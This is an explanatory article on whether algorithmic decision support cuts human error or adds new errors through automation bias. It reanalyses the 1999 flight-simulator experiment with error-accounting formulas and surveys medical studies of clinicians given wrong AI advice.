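# Whether algorithmic decision support reduces human error or replaces it with new errors

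## What decision support is and why the question was raised

Decision support is software that gives a person advice, a score, an alert or a pre-filled choice but leaves the decision to that person. A prescribing program warns a doctor that two drugs interact badly. A risk tool estimates for a judge how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and a cockpit display shows the crew which engine is on fire. Organisations usually introduce such software to help people make fewer mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, called "reducing human error" the ubiquitous goal of these aids.

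A person using decision support software can make mistakes they would not have made alone, for instance by trusting a false warning. An organisation that wants to know whether it has gained anything from the software has to count both the mistakes it prevents and the mistakes it introduces.

### Support and automation

In full automation, the software decides, and nobody reviews the case before the decision takes effect. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives examples of both automation and decision support in its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). In the automated example, a bank's system uses a customer's spending and repayments to set a new credit limit on the spot, and no employee looks at the case unless the customer objects. An employer uses decision support when its clocking-in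 system flags a worker who has been late a certain number of times, and a personnel manager looks at the record and decides whether to issue a warning.

The ICO says the manager must review each recommendation while the result can still change, and must have the authority to change it and enough training to understand what the system can get wrong. Spot checks do not qualify, because some decisions then go through unseen. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their recruitment software was decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved. If a manager approves every recommendation after a glance, the manager and software together make the same errors as the software alone, so a study of the pair is in effect a study of automation.

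Under American law, some software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment is not regulated as a medical device. One condition, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software should let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely primarily on the recommendation. This condition concerns the software's purpose, and whether a busy doctor actually reviews the basis is a separate, empirical question.

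### What counts as an error

To call a decision wrong, someone has to know the right answer, which researchers call the ground truth. It has to come from a source other than the person and the software under study. If a hospital scored its radiologists by how often they agreed with a program that reads scans, a radiologist who copied all of the program's answers, including its mistakes, would get a perfect score.

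In a laboratory, the experimenter can set the correct answer. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a flight simulation in which the gauges were always right and the participants knew it, so any response that contradicted the gauges was an error. Outside the laboratory, the correct answer may become known only later, as when a biopsy settles what a scan showed, or it may never become known. A bank, for example, does not find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

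A person can make two kinds of error: a miss, which is a failure to respond to a real problem, and a false alarm, which is a response to a problem that isn't there. Software often reduces one kind while increasing the other. Imagine a radiologist who reads 1,000 scans, ten of which show a tumour. Alone, she misses three tumours and calls back 40 healthy patients. With software that marks suspicious areas, she misses one and calls back 70. Her total errors rise from 43 to 71, but she has still improved if one missed tumour counts as much as twenty needless call-backs. The error counts don't determine how much weight a miss should get, and readers of a study that reports only misses can't see that this choice has to be made.

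Researchers also have to decide whether to measure process errors, which reviewers find by judging decisions from the records, or outcomes for the people affected. A doctor can prescribe twice the proper dose without harming the patient, because a pharmacist caught the mistake or the drug was harmless at that dose, and a sound decision can still end badly. Among the trials in *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions*, a Paris team counted errors in dispensing drugs, while a team in Limoges counted patients whose treatment failed. A fall in dispensing errors is good news, but it isn't yet evidence that patients were healthier.

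### Automation bias

People who use decision support sometimes rely on its advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking other evidence. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a pilot flying on autopilot may let the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter shows the change. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on the system's recommendation while the instruments show nothing wrong.

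*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats contrary evidence as part of the concept of automation bias. On this account, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction against his own instruments may show the bias, but a pilot who follows the same instruction with nothing to contradict it does not. The account would also excuse an operator whose workload left no reasonable chance to check. This definition is sensible for studying negligence and blame, as the paper does, but too narrow for counting errors. The pilot with no contrary instruments still went the wrong way, and perhaps would not have done so without the software. Errors that come with decision support are therefore a wider class than automation bias, and a study that measures only the bias will undercount them.

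People can also trust software too little. After seeing it fail, they may reject its advice even where it does better than they do, which is known as algorithm aversion. Rejecting good advice usually leaves an old error in place without adding a new one, so the software removes fewer mistakes than it could.

### The remark of 1999

By the late 1990s, computers that monitored and advised were common in cockpits, intensive care units and nuclear power plants. The aviation industry and its regulators pushed for more automation because many accidents seemed to come from human error, according to Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago. She worked with Kathleen Mosier of San Francisco State University and Mark Burdick of NASA's Ames Research Center.

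The three researchers wrote in 1999 that "remarkably few" studies had examined whether the aids lowered the rate of error. The existing evidence was consistent with the aids removing some human errors and partly replacing them with errors of a new type. The researchers ran an experiment in which student volunteers performed a simulated flight task with and without an aid.

In 1992, Mosier and other researchers compared pilots using a paper checklist with pilots using an automated one that told them to shut down the wrong engine, a study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe as seminal. A test of that kind shows what people do when the software is wrong, but not whether software that is right most of the time reduces errors overall, which is what its buyers wanted to know.

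In a 2000 interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics*, Skitka said, "Changing the context changes the opportunity for error." A pilot without an aid scans the gauges because nothing else will reveal a fault. When a computer alerts the pilot to faults, part of the job becomes waiting for alerts. Some old mistakes become unlikely, but the pilot can now miss a fault because the computer failed to detect it.

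The remark came up again twenty-two years later, this time about organisations. *Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) examines who is responsible for a decision when managers bring in software and caseworkers have to use it. The caseworkers usually have no say in the purchase, yet their managers expect them to decide faster, and they remain responsible for the results. A caseworker who used to assess files may now have to question a computer's suggestions instead, with no training for it. The paper also notes that biased software can affect far more people than one biased official. These conditions make the old worry more pressing, since a caseworker with less time per file has less time to notice that a suggestion is wrong.

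Adensamer and colleagues were writing about responsibility and did not survey the evidence afresh. They repeated the 1999 remark in a single sentence, citing a page of the original article. That sentence shows only that three psychologists saw a shortage of studies in 1999, though its present tense makes it easy to read as a finding about 2021.

The remark is now out of date, at least for medicine, where there are enough randomised trials of electronic aids to pool, as *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions* does. But the gap persists in places. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions*, a 2026 review of software that helps doctors interpret ultrasound images of growths beneath the lining of the gut, found no study designed to test whether a wrong recommendation can overturn a doctor's correct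 reading.

### Reasons to expect improvement, and reasons for doubt

The case for decision support is that people decide inconsistently and have more to keep track of than they can attend to. Two caseworkers can read the same file differently, and one caseworker can read it differently at the end of a long day. Software applies the same rule every time and doesn't tire. Green (2022) is a critic of how governments use these tools, but in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* he acknowledges evidence that algorithms make some policy-relevant predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants do.

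After hospitals introduced a program called OncoDoc2, the share of decisions by breast cancer teams that followed clinical guidelines rose from 79.2% to 93.4%, according to *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*. This is a large change, but in process rather than patient outcomes. Following the guidelines also may not be right for a particular patient, since a team may have a good reason to depart from them.

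Green points to high error rates in algorithms that governments have used in criminal justice, education, policing and welfare. In decision support, the software proposes and a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. Green examined 41 policies that rely on this arrangement and concluded that most of the research suggests people cannot reliably catch the mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey reached a similar view of automation bias in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found it in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training does not prevent it. Their conclusion about training may be a little strong, because in one of the experiments that Skitka reported to NASA, students who had learned about omission and commission errors beforehand made fewer commission errors, though no fewer omission errors.

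Fatigue and overload are arguments both for and against decision support. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks, and when they are at the end of a shift. So the exhausted clinicians who have the most to gain from good advice are also the least likely to notice bad advice. A program's reliability is also both a benefit and a risk, because users have little reason to keep checking a program that is nearly always right.

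Green's evidence is mainly about whether people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, so it doesn't show that decision support makes things worse. A doctor may be bad at catching a prescribing program's mistakes and still prescribe better with it than without it, if the program is right often enough about things the doctor would have missed. Optimists mostly discuss cases where the software is right and sceptics cases where it is wrong, so both can be correct about the cases they describe. They disagree about how common each kind of case is and how people behave in each.

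A study of decision support can measure three things: the errors people stopped making once they had the software (errors removed), the errors they made only because they had it (errors added), and the net change, which is errors added minus errors removed. A negative net change means fewer errors overall. Measuring any of these requires comparing aided decisions with unaided decisions of the same kind, and many designs measure only some of them. An experiment that gives people wrong advice measures errors added and little else. A hospital that counts its mistakes before and after a new system may measure the net change correctly without learning how many errors were removed or added. A fall from 100 errors to 80 could mean 20 removed and none added, or 60 removed and 40 added.

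## The 1999 flight-simulator experiment and how to add up the errors

A reader can work out all three quantities from the experiment that Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, because it had an unaided group and the researchers knew for every event whether the aid was right. Skitka's NASA report has the fullest figures.

### The task

Eighty undergraduates took part, half with the aid and half without, and each sat alone at a screen with four panels. In one panel, the student used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with a symbol for the aircraft, a continuous task that took most of the student's attention. Another panel showed the aircraft moving across a map, and the student had to press a button of the matching colour whenever it passed a red or blue triangle. A third panel held four gauges. The student had to press a gauge's button when it went into its red zone, or a reset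 button when three went into the red together. A gauge returned to normal by itself after ten seconds, so a student who hadn't looked by then missed the event.

The eight flights lasted a little over eight minutes each and contained 100 events in total: 22 triangles, 56 single gauges and 22 triple gauges. The aided group's fourth panel showed messages from an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. Its messages were right on 88 events. On six it gave no prompt, though the gauges or the map showed that the student should act. On another six it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways. On a questionnaire afterwards, all of them remembered that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

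### The results

On the 88 events where the aid was right, aided students responded correctly 83.03 times on average and unaided students 71.85 times. On the six events without a prompt, aided students missed an average of 2.44 and unaided students 0.18. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none. Over all 100 events, the aided group averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided group 83.68.

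The aid therefore reduced errors by about five per 100 events. The reduction was narrowly statistically significant. The variance Skitka reports implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 9.5 fewer errors per 100 events. The aided students were no better with the joystick, and they found the session just as difficult as the others did.

Following the aid's recommendations every time would have got 88 events right, so the students with the aid did barely better than the aid would have done alone. Skitka remarked on how closely people's performance matched the aid's reliability. The match is partly a coincidence, because the students got about five events wrong when the aid was right, which nearly offset the 5.6 of 12 they got right when it failed. If they had handled those 12 failures as well as the unaided group handled the same events, they would have got about 95 right.

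The same pattern appeared in an air-traffic task in which people had to detect aircraft on conflicting paths. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) compared manual work with using an aid at several levels of reliability. People were more accurate than in manual work when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong. The 1999 participants were students with ten minutes of practice, but later experiments found that professionals also followed wrong advice.

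### Why the published abstract gives the opposite impression

In the abstract of their journal article, Skitka and colleagues wrote that participants without the aid "out-performed" participants with it "on a monitoring task". But in the NASA report on the same experiment, the aided group did better on the totals. Aviation Today, in its account of the article, reported 80 volunteers and error rates of 65%, 41% and 3%, which correspond to 3.92, 2.44 and 0.18 errors out of six.

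The difference depends on which events the researchers compared. The aided group did better on the 88 routine events and on the total, and the two groups did equally well on the joystick task. Unaided students did better only where the aid failed. The aid failed in two ways, but the researchers compared the groups only on the missing prompts, because they held that nobody can make a commission error without an aid to follow. So the sentence in the abstract almost certainly refers to the six events with missing prompts, out of 100 events in total.

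Those six events are a fair test of whether people with an aid watch their instruments less closely, and Aviation Today quotes the researchers' answer: "Put simply, the answer is yes." But the six events leave out every event on which the aid worked, so they are a poor measure of whether it lowers the error rate. Someone who read only the abstract would reasonably think that the aid did more harm than good. Aviation Today's writer took the results as a cause for alarm about modern cockpit design and did not mention that the aided group made fewer errors in total.

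The abstract of the NASA report is more balanced, as Skitka gives both totals and calls the improvement modest. But it wrongly presents the totals as results for only the events on which the aid was right, when they cover all 100. It also puts the aided students' accuracy on the missing prompts at 65%, although 2.44 misses out of six make it 59%. Students followed wrong recommendations 65% of the time, so the two figures may have been mixed up.

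### The accounting

The same sums work for any study that separates right advice from wrong. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, and count silence as wrong advice when there was something to report. Let *u* be the error rate of unaided people and *s* the error rate of people with the system. The subscripts R and W mark the cases where the advice is right and where it is wrong. Then:

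errors removed = (1 − a)(u_R − s_R)

errors added = a(s_W − u_W)

net change = errors added − errors removed

The first line is the share of cases with right advice multiplied by the drop in the error rate. The second line is the share with wrong advice multiplied by the rise in the error rate. Unaided people receive no advice, so u_W is their error rate on the cases where the system would have given wrong advice.

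For the flight experiment the counts per 100 events are as follows.

| Events | Number | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 16.15 | 4.97 | −11.18 |
| No prompt | 6 | 0.18 | 2.44 | +2.26 |
| Wrong recommendation | 6 | 0 (inferred) | 3.92 | +3.92 |
| All | 100 | 16.33 | 11.33 | −5.00 |

In the formula, a is 0.12. When the advice was right, the students' error rate fell from 0.1835 to 0.0565, and multiplying that difference by 0.88 gives 11.2 errors removed per 100 events. When the advice was wrong, their error rate rose from 0.015 to 0.53, and multiplying that difference by 0.12 gives 6.2 errors added per 100 events. The aid therefore produced a net reduction of 5.0 errors per 100 events, with the added errors cancelling 55% of its benefit.

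One number in the table is inferred. Skitka does not give the unaided group's score on the six wrong-recommendation events, but subtracting the group's other scores from its total leaves 6.01 out of six, which rounds to full marks. This fits her remark that commission errors are possible only with an aid. Full marks may still overstate how well the unaided students did, because they got 18% of the routine events wrong. If they had done as badly on these six events, they would have made 1.1 errors there, the errors added would come to 5.1, and the net fall would be 6.1 instead of 5.0.

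The researchers also scored events with missing prompts more leniently than routine events. They counted any response to a missing-prompt event, even a press of the wrong button, as a sign that the student had noticed it, but accepted only the correct response to a routine event. That is probably why unaided students failed on 3% of the events with missing prompts and 18% of the routine ones, although the two kinds looked the same to them. Stricter scoring of the missing-prompt events would have added errors in both groups, but we can't tell which group would have had more added without the original records.

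The formula also relies on group averages, which can hide changes in opposite directions, and better data from the same design would not fix this. Suppose a student reads a correct message about a gauge but hastily presses the wrong button, on an event she would have got right alone. Because the advice was right, the formula subtracts this error from the errors removed instead of counting it as added. The figures of 11.2 removed and 6.2 added are therefore minimums, and the true figures could be 13 and 8. The net change would be the same, because hidden errors raise both figures equally.

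### How often the aid can be wrong

Each right recommendation saved the students 0.127 errors on average, and each failure of the aid cost them 0.515. It took about four right recommendations to make up for one failure. An aid that fails once in five events is therefore close to useless on this task. Setting errors removed equal to errors added gives the exact point:

break-even a = (u_R − s_R) / [(u_R − s_R) + (s_W − u_W)]

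With these data, the break-even failure rate is 0.127 / 0.642, or 19.8%. The aid in the experiment failed on 12% of events, so it removed more errors than it added. If it had failed on 25%, with the other rates unchanged, it would have removed 9.5 errors per 100 events and added 12.9.

The kind of failure also matters, because students followed wrong recommendations far more often than they missed unprompted events. The aid could have failed on up to 25% of events and still been worth having if every failure had been a missing prompt, but only up to 16% if every failure had been a wrong recommendation. On these figures, a designer would do better to trade wrong recommendations for missing prompts where possible, for example by having the aid stay silent when its sensors disagree.

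The 20% break-even point may not hold for other jobs, because the fewer mistakes people make without help, the more reliable a system has to be before it helps them. The unaided students made a great many mistakes, with a joystick in one hand and ten seconds to spot each gauge. If people erred in only 2% of cases, even a system that prevented every one of those mistakes would save at most 0.02 errors per case. If its failures misled them as often as the aid misled the students, the break-even point would fall to just under 4%.

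### When errors differ in cost

So far every error has counted equally. That is reasonable for the simulator, where neither a missed triangle nor a wrongly pressed button had any consequences. In a real cockpit, errors vary in severity, from a late radio call, which is a nuisance, to shutting down a healthy engine, which can kill people.

If an added error does twice as much harm as a removed one, the 6.2 added errors count as much as 12.4 removed ones. That is more than the 11.2 errors the aid removed, so the net gain of 5.0 becomes a net loss of 1.2. In this experiment, the aid does more harm than good once an added error is more than 1.8 times as harmful as a removed one. When added errors are twice as harmful, the break-even share of wrong advice drops from 20% to 11%.

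A plain count of errors can also understate the system's value, if the system catches dangerous problems and its own failures concern trivial ones. Whether the count understates or overstates that value depends on the work, but there is some reason to worry that it overstates it. Skitka points out that designers cannot program an aid for every contingency. Its failures will therefore tend to occur in unusual situations, where a person's judgement may matter most. The flight experiment cannot test this, because the researchers spread the failures evenly over ordinary events.

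### Why the rates may not stay fixed

The break-even calculation treats s_W, the error rate on wrong advice, as a constant. But s_W depends on how often people look at anything besides the advice, and that may change as the system changes.

Three further studies in the NASA report suggest that the students in the flight task had failed to look at their gauges. In one of them, 61 students imagined that they were supervising a nuclear reactor. The computer and the gauges gave conflicting information about whether the core was overheating, and the students read both in plain words before deciding which to follow. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.04, so there was no general preference for the computer. Scenarios about an aeroplane and a car produced no such preference either. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task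 had acted before checking the gauges, rather than checking them and dismissing what they showed. The evidence is indirect, because making a written choice without time pressure is very different from doing a joystick task, but it fits the finding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

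A student who checked every event in the 1999 experiment would have found that the aid failed about once in eight events, whereas a student checking an aid that fails once in a thousand would find only one failure per thousand checks. People check less when failures are rarer, so each remaining failure is more likely to be missed.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments on alarm systems and found that people acted on alarms without verifying them more often when a larger share of the alarms were genuine. They also accepted the system's silence without looking more often when its silence more reliably meant that nothing was wrong. Checking seemed to fall faster for silences than for alarms, although that difference was only marginally significant.

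*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers a recent example from people who supervise AI programs that write code. In interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another recalled being shocked by an invented citation into verifying things again. Twelve people's recollections are weak evidence, but the researchers also ran an experiment in which 36 participants worked with a coding program. The participants readily spotted faulty code when an automatic check visibly failed, but they often missed defects that the checks had let through, while feeling confident that the code was sound. People don't start checking again because of a failure they haven't noticed, so they can go on trusting a system that fails more often than they know.

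The flight students' opinions of the aid point the same way, though less clearly. Students who thought the aid gave wrong recommendations more often also followed fewer of the wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka's commentary reverses this, as if confidence in the aid went with fewer errors, but she correlated errors with each student's estimate of how often the aid was wrong. The cause could run in either direction, because a student who catches more wrong recommendations will report more of them. On average the students were too pessimistic, guessing that 82% of the aid's recommendations were right when 94% were, but they still followed about two in three of the wrong ones. Evidently, a general awareness that the aid could fail was not enough to make them check.

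The effort needed to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

Skitka tried to lower s_W in a follow-up with 144 students. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every recommendation made a difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error did reduce commission errors, to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. If the original aided group had improved by the same amount, its added errors would have fallen from 6.2 to 4.9 per 100 events, and the break-even point would have risen to about 24%. The follow-up had no unaided group, so it cannot be used to calculate a net change.

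According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect ...*, people depend less on a diagnostic aid as its reliability drops, but below a reliability of roughly 75% they may keep using it even when they would do better to ignore it. People who doubt a system will catch more of its wrong advice but also reject more of its right advice, so s_W falls while s_R rises. The true break-even point could therefore be above or below the 20% calculated from fixed rates.

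Declining vigilance can offset much of the benefit of better software. If engineers halved the aid's failures from 12% to 6% of events and the students' behaviour stayed the same, the net fall in errors would grow from 5.0 to 8.9 per 100 events. If the students instead stopped checking altogether, every remaining failure would become an error, and the net fall would be only 6.0.

This loss is limited because a failure of the aid can cause at most one error per event. If correct advice keeps preventing errors at the same rate, an aid that is wrong on fewer than about 11% of events will reduce errors on this task even among people who catch none of its failures. If an added error does twice as much harm as a removed one, the threshold is about 6%.

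## Laboratory experiments with wrong advice

Jovchevski and colleagues report that in the 1992 engine-fire experiment, 75% of the pilots with the automated checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper checklist. The automated checklist therefore accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points, and the other 25 would probably have occurred without it. This is why experiments with wrong advice need an unaided comparison, but some of the best-known ones don't have one.

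Many of the later experiments involve doctors or medical students. The researchers usually decide which cases get wrong advice and randomly assign who sees which case with which advice. They can then be fairly confident that any difference in errors came from the advice and not from differences between the patients or the doctors.

### Simulated prescribing

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine imaginary patients on a mock hospital system. Each patient had a short history and a list of three or eight drugs. One drug on every list posed a danger to that patient, ranging from significant to potentially lethal. The students could look up any drug in a standard reference from the prescribing screen.

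Each student received no alerts for three patients, correct alerts for three and incorrect alerts for three. Correct alerts flagged only the dangerous drug, while incorrect alerts flagged a safe drug and missed the dangerous one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that students should always check them against the reference work.

| Errors per 100 patients | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
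|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1 | 8.3 | 77.8 |
| Withheld a safe drug | 7.4 | 5.3 | 64.3 |
| Both | 56.5 | 13.6 | 142.1 |

The paper describes the changes in the first row as "40.8% fewer" and "28.7% more" errors, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, correct alerts cut the number of missed dangers by 83% and incorrect alerts raised it by 58%. The students also sometimes overrode correct alerts, often for reasons such as the patient already taking the drug regularly.

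By the same calculation as for the flight experiment, the students made 43 fewer errors per 100 patients when the alerts were correct and 86 more when they were incorrect, so the system would have no net effect on errors if it were wrong for a third of patients. It was actually wrong for about half of them, and the students made about 21 more errors per 100 patients with alerts than without. If it had been wrong for 5% and the students had responded the same way, they would have made 36 fewer. The experiment gives good estimates of how correct and incorrect alerts affect these students, but a hospital can't use it to determine whether its own system reduces errors, because the researchers chose how often the alerts were wrong.

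They also chose how many lists contained a dangerous drug. Suppose one list in 20 did. Correct alerts would then prevent about two errors per 100 lists, but false alerts on four lists in 100 would lead students to withhold slightly more than two safe drugs. When dangers are rare, even a low rate of false alerts can cancel the benefit, at least if the two kinds of error count equally.

More than half of the students rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and without alerts they missed nearly half of the dangerous drugs. Experienced doctors would presumably miss fewer, so correct alerts would have fewer errors to prevent.

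### Reading scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

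| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The 60-point drop among the inexperienced radiologists compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so it doesn't show how many errors the wrong suggestions added. Measuring that requires results for unaided reading, which the paper's abstract doesn't give. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60% of the mammograms correctly unaided, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points. If they would have graded only 30% correctly, the wrong suggestions lowered it by 10 points, and most of the gap came from right suggestions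 raising it.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, has the same problem. It counts every answer that matches wrong advice as automation bias, although some residents might have given the same wrong answer unaided.

In a 2026 experiment, Taib and colleagues had ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examine 60 sets of mammograms with and without marks from an AI system (described in Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). Of the cancers that the system had failed to mark, the median reader found 71% when unaided and 39% with the system. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with the system's mistakes, so the result is a poor guide to how many cancers readers would miss in an ordinary clinic.

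False marks can also mislead readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the system marked a harmless feature, the share of readings that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. It fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, and a slightly higher suspicion rating would not always have changed a patient's treatment.

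### Biased models and explanations

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether people are less likely to follow wrong advice when they are shown how the software reached it. The study included 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. The participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time.

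Each participant then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had biased. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased one lowered it by 11.3, so the gain from about four cases with the standard model would offset the loss from one with the biased model.

Half of the participants also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had used. Some of these explanations should have revealed the bias, because they showed the model relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Accuracy with the biased model still fell by 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 13.2), so the explanations did not remove all of the harm. The improvement of 2.3 points over the group without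 explanations was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues concluded that explanations did not mitigate the harm, but that interval includes a benefit large enough to undo more than half of it.

### Wrong advice from language models

A doctor who consults a language model gets a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it. Researchers have run several randomised experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. The accuracy of those two models is now mostly of historical interest, but how doctors respond to a confident wrong answer will probably stay relevant for longer, because newer models still give some.

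In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 American doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors therefore gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, and the main loss was in errors that it could have prevented but didn't.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested a version of GPT customised to work with doctors, including a display that combined the doctor's assessment with the AI's and included a critique of both. Doctors scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when they saw the AI's opinion first, and 6.8 points higher when they saw it after giving their own.

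In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues planted errors in the advice, which neither trial did. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

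The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those with altered advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that around 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the average also includes doctors who never saw the wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI, so, like the mammography experiment, it compares good advice with bad advice and does not measure how many errors the bad advice added.

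Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, used GPT-4's own mistakes instead of planting any. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases and assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI. Accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the plain diagnosis and 2.5 points higher with the ranked list, but neither difference was statistically significant.

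Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning succeeded because it helped doctors spot the model's errors. Their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they saw the reasoning, 25% to 31% when they saw the plain diagnosis, and 63% to 80% when the wrong diagnosis was at the top of a ranked list. The reasoning may have helped mainly because it came with better advice and because doctors accepted that advice slightly more often. GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it did not. Among cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

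In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors recognise rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased, misleading answers sharply reduced the benefit, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

### Why people follow wrong advice

A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but a suggested diagnosis is harder to check because doing so takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez hypothesizes that this may explain why AI has helped doctors more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, but no one has tested this directly. Easy access to the evidence is not enough to prevent errors. Students in the prescribing experiment could open the reference work from the alert itself,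 but they still withheld the safe drug in 64% of the cases with a false alert.

People also need some idea of the right answer before they can recognise a bad one. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university, to predict strangers' results on a maths test from short personal profiles. The researchers report in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs, that students who could adjust a recommended estimate were less likely to do so when its error was large than when it was small. When they did adjust a badly wrong estimate, they also changed it by less. The students had little besides the profiles to help them recognise large errors.

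Workload is a common explanation for automation bias, but the evidence is mixed. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, researchers long thought that the bias occurred only when people had several tasks at once, but a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found it in single tasks too. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor longer lists of drugs made the students more likely to follow incorrect alerts. This is only weak evidence against workload as a cause. Without alerts, the students missed dangerous drugs about as often on long lists as on short ones, so the long lists were probably not much harder. After an interruption, the screen still showed their half-finished orders, so resuming was easy.

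Experience gave some protection in both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier's team in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not announced. Knowing the work well may reduce errors while years of watching a system perform well may increase them, and a radiologist trying an unfamiliar program in an experiment has only the first kind of experience.

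Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which participants looked at all the information they needed to recognise wrong advice and followed it anyway, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never consult the contrary evidence from people who know about it but still defer to the system. Someone who looks at the evidence without taking it in fits neither description well. Forcing users to open the evidence will help those who wouldn't have looked, but perhaps not the others.

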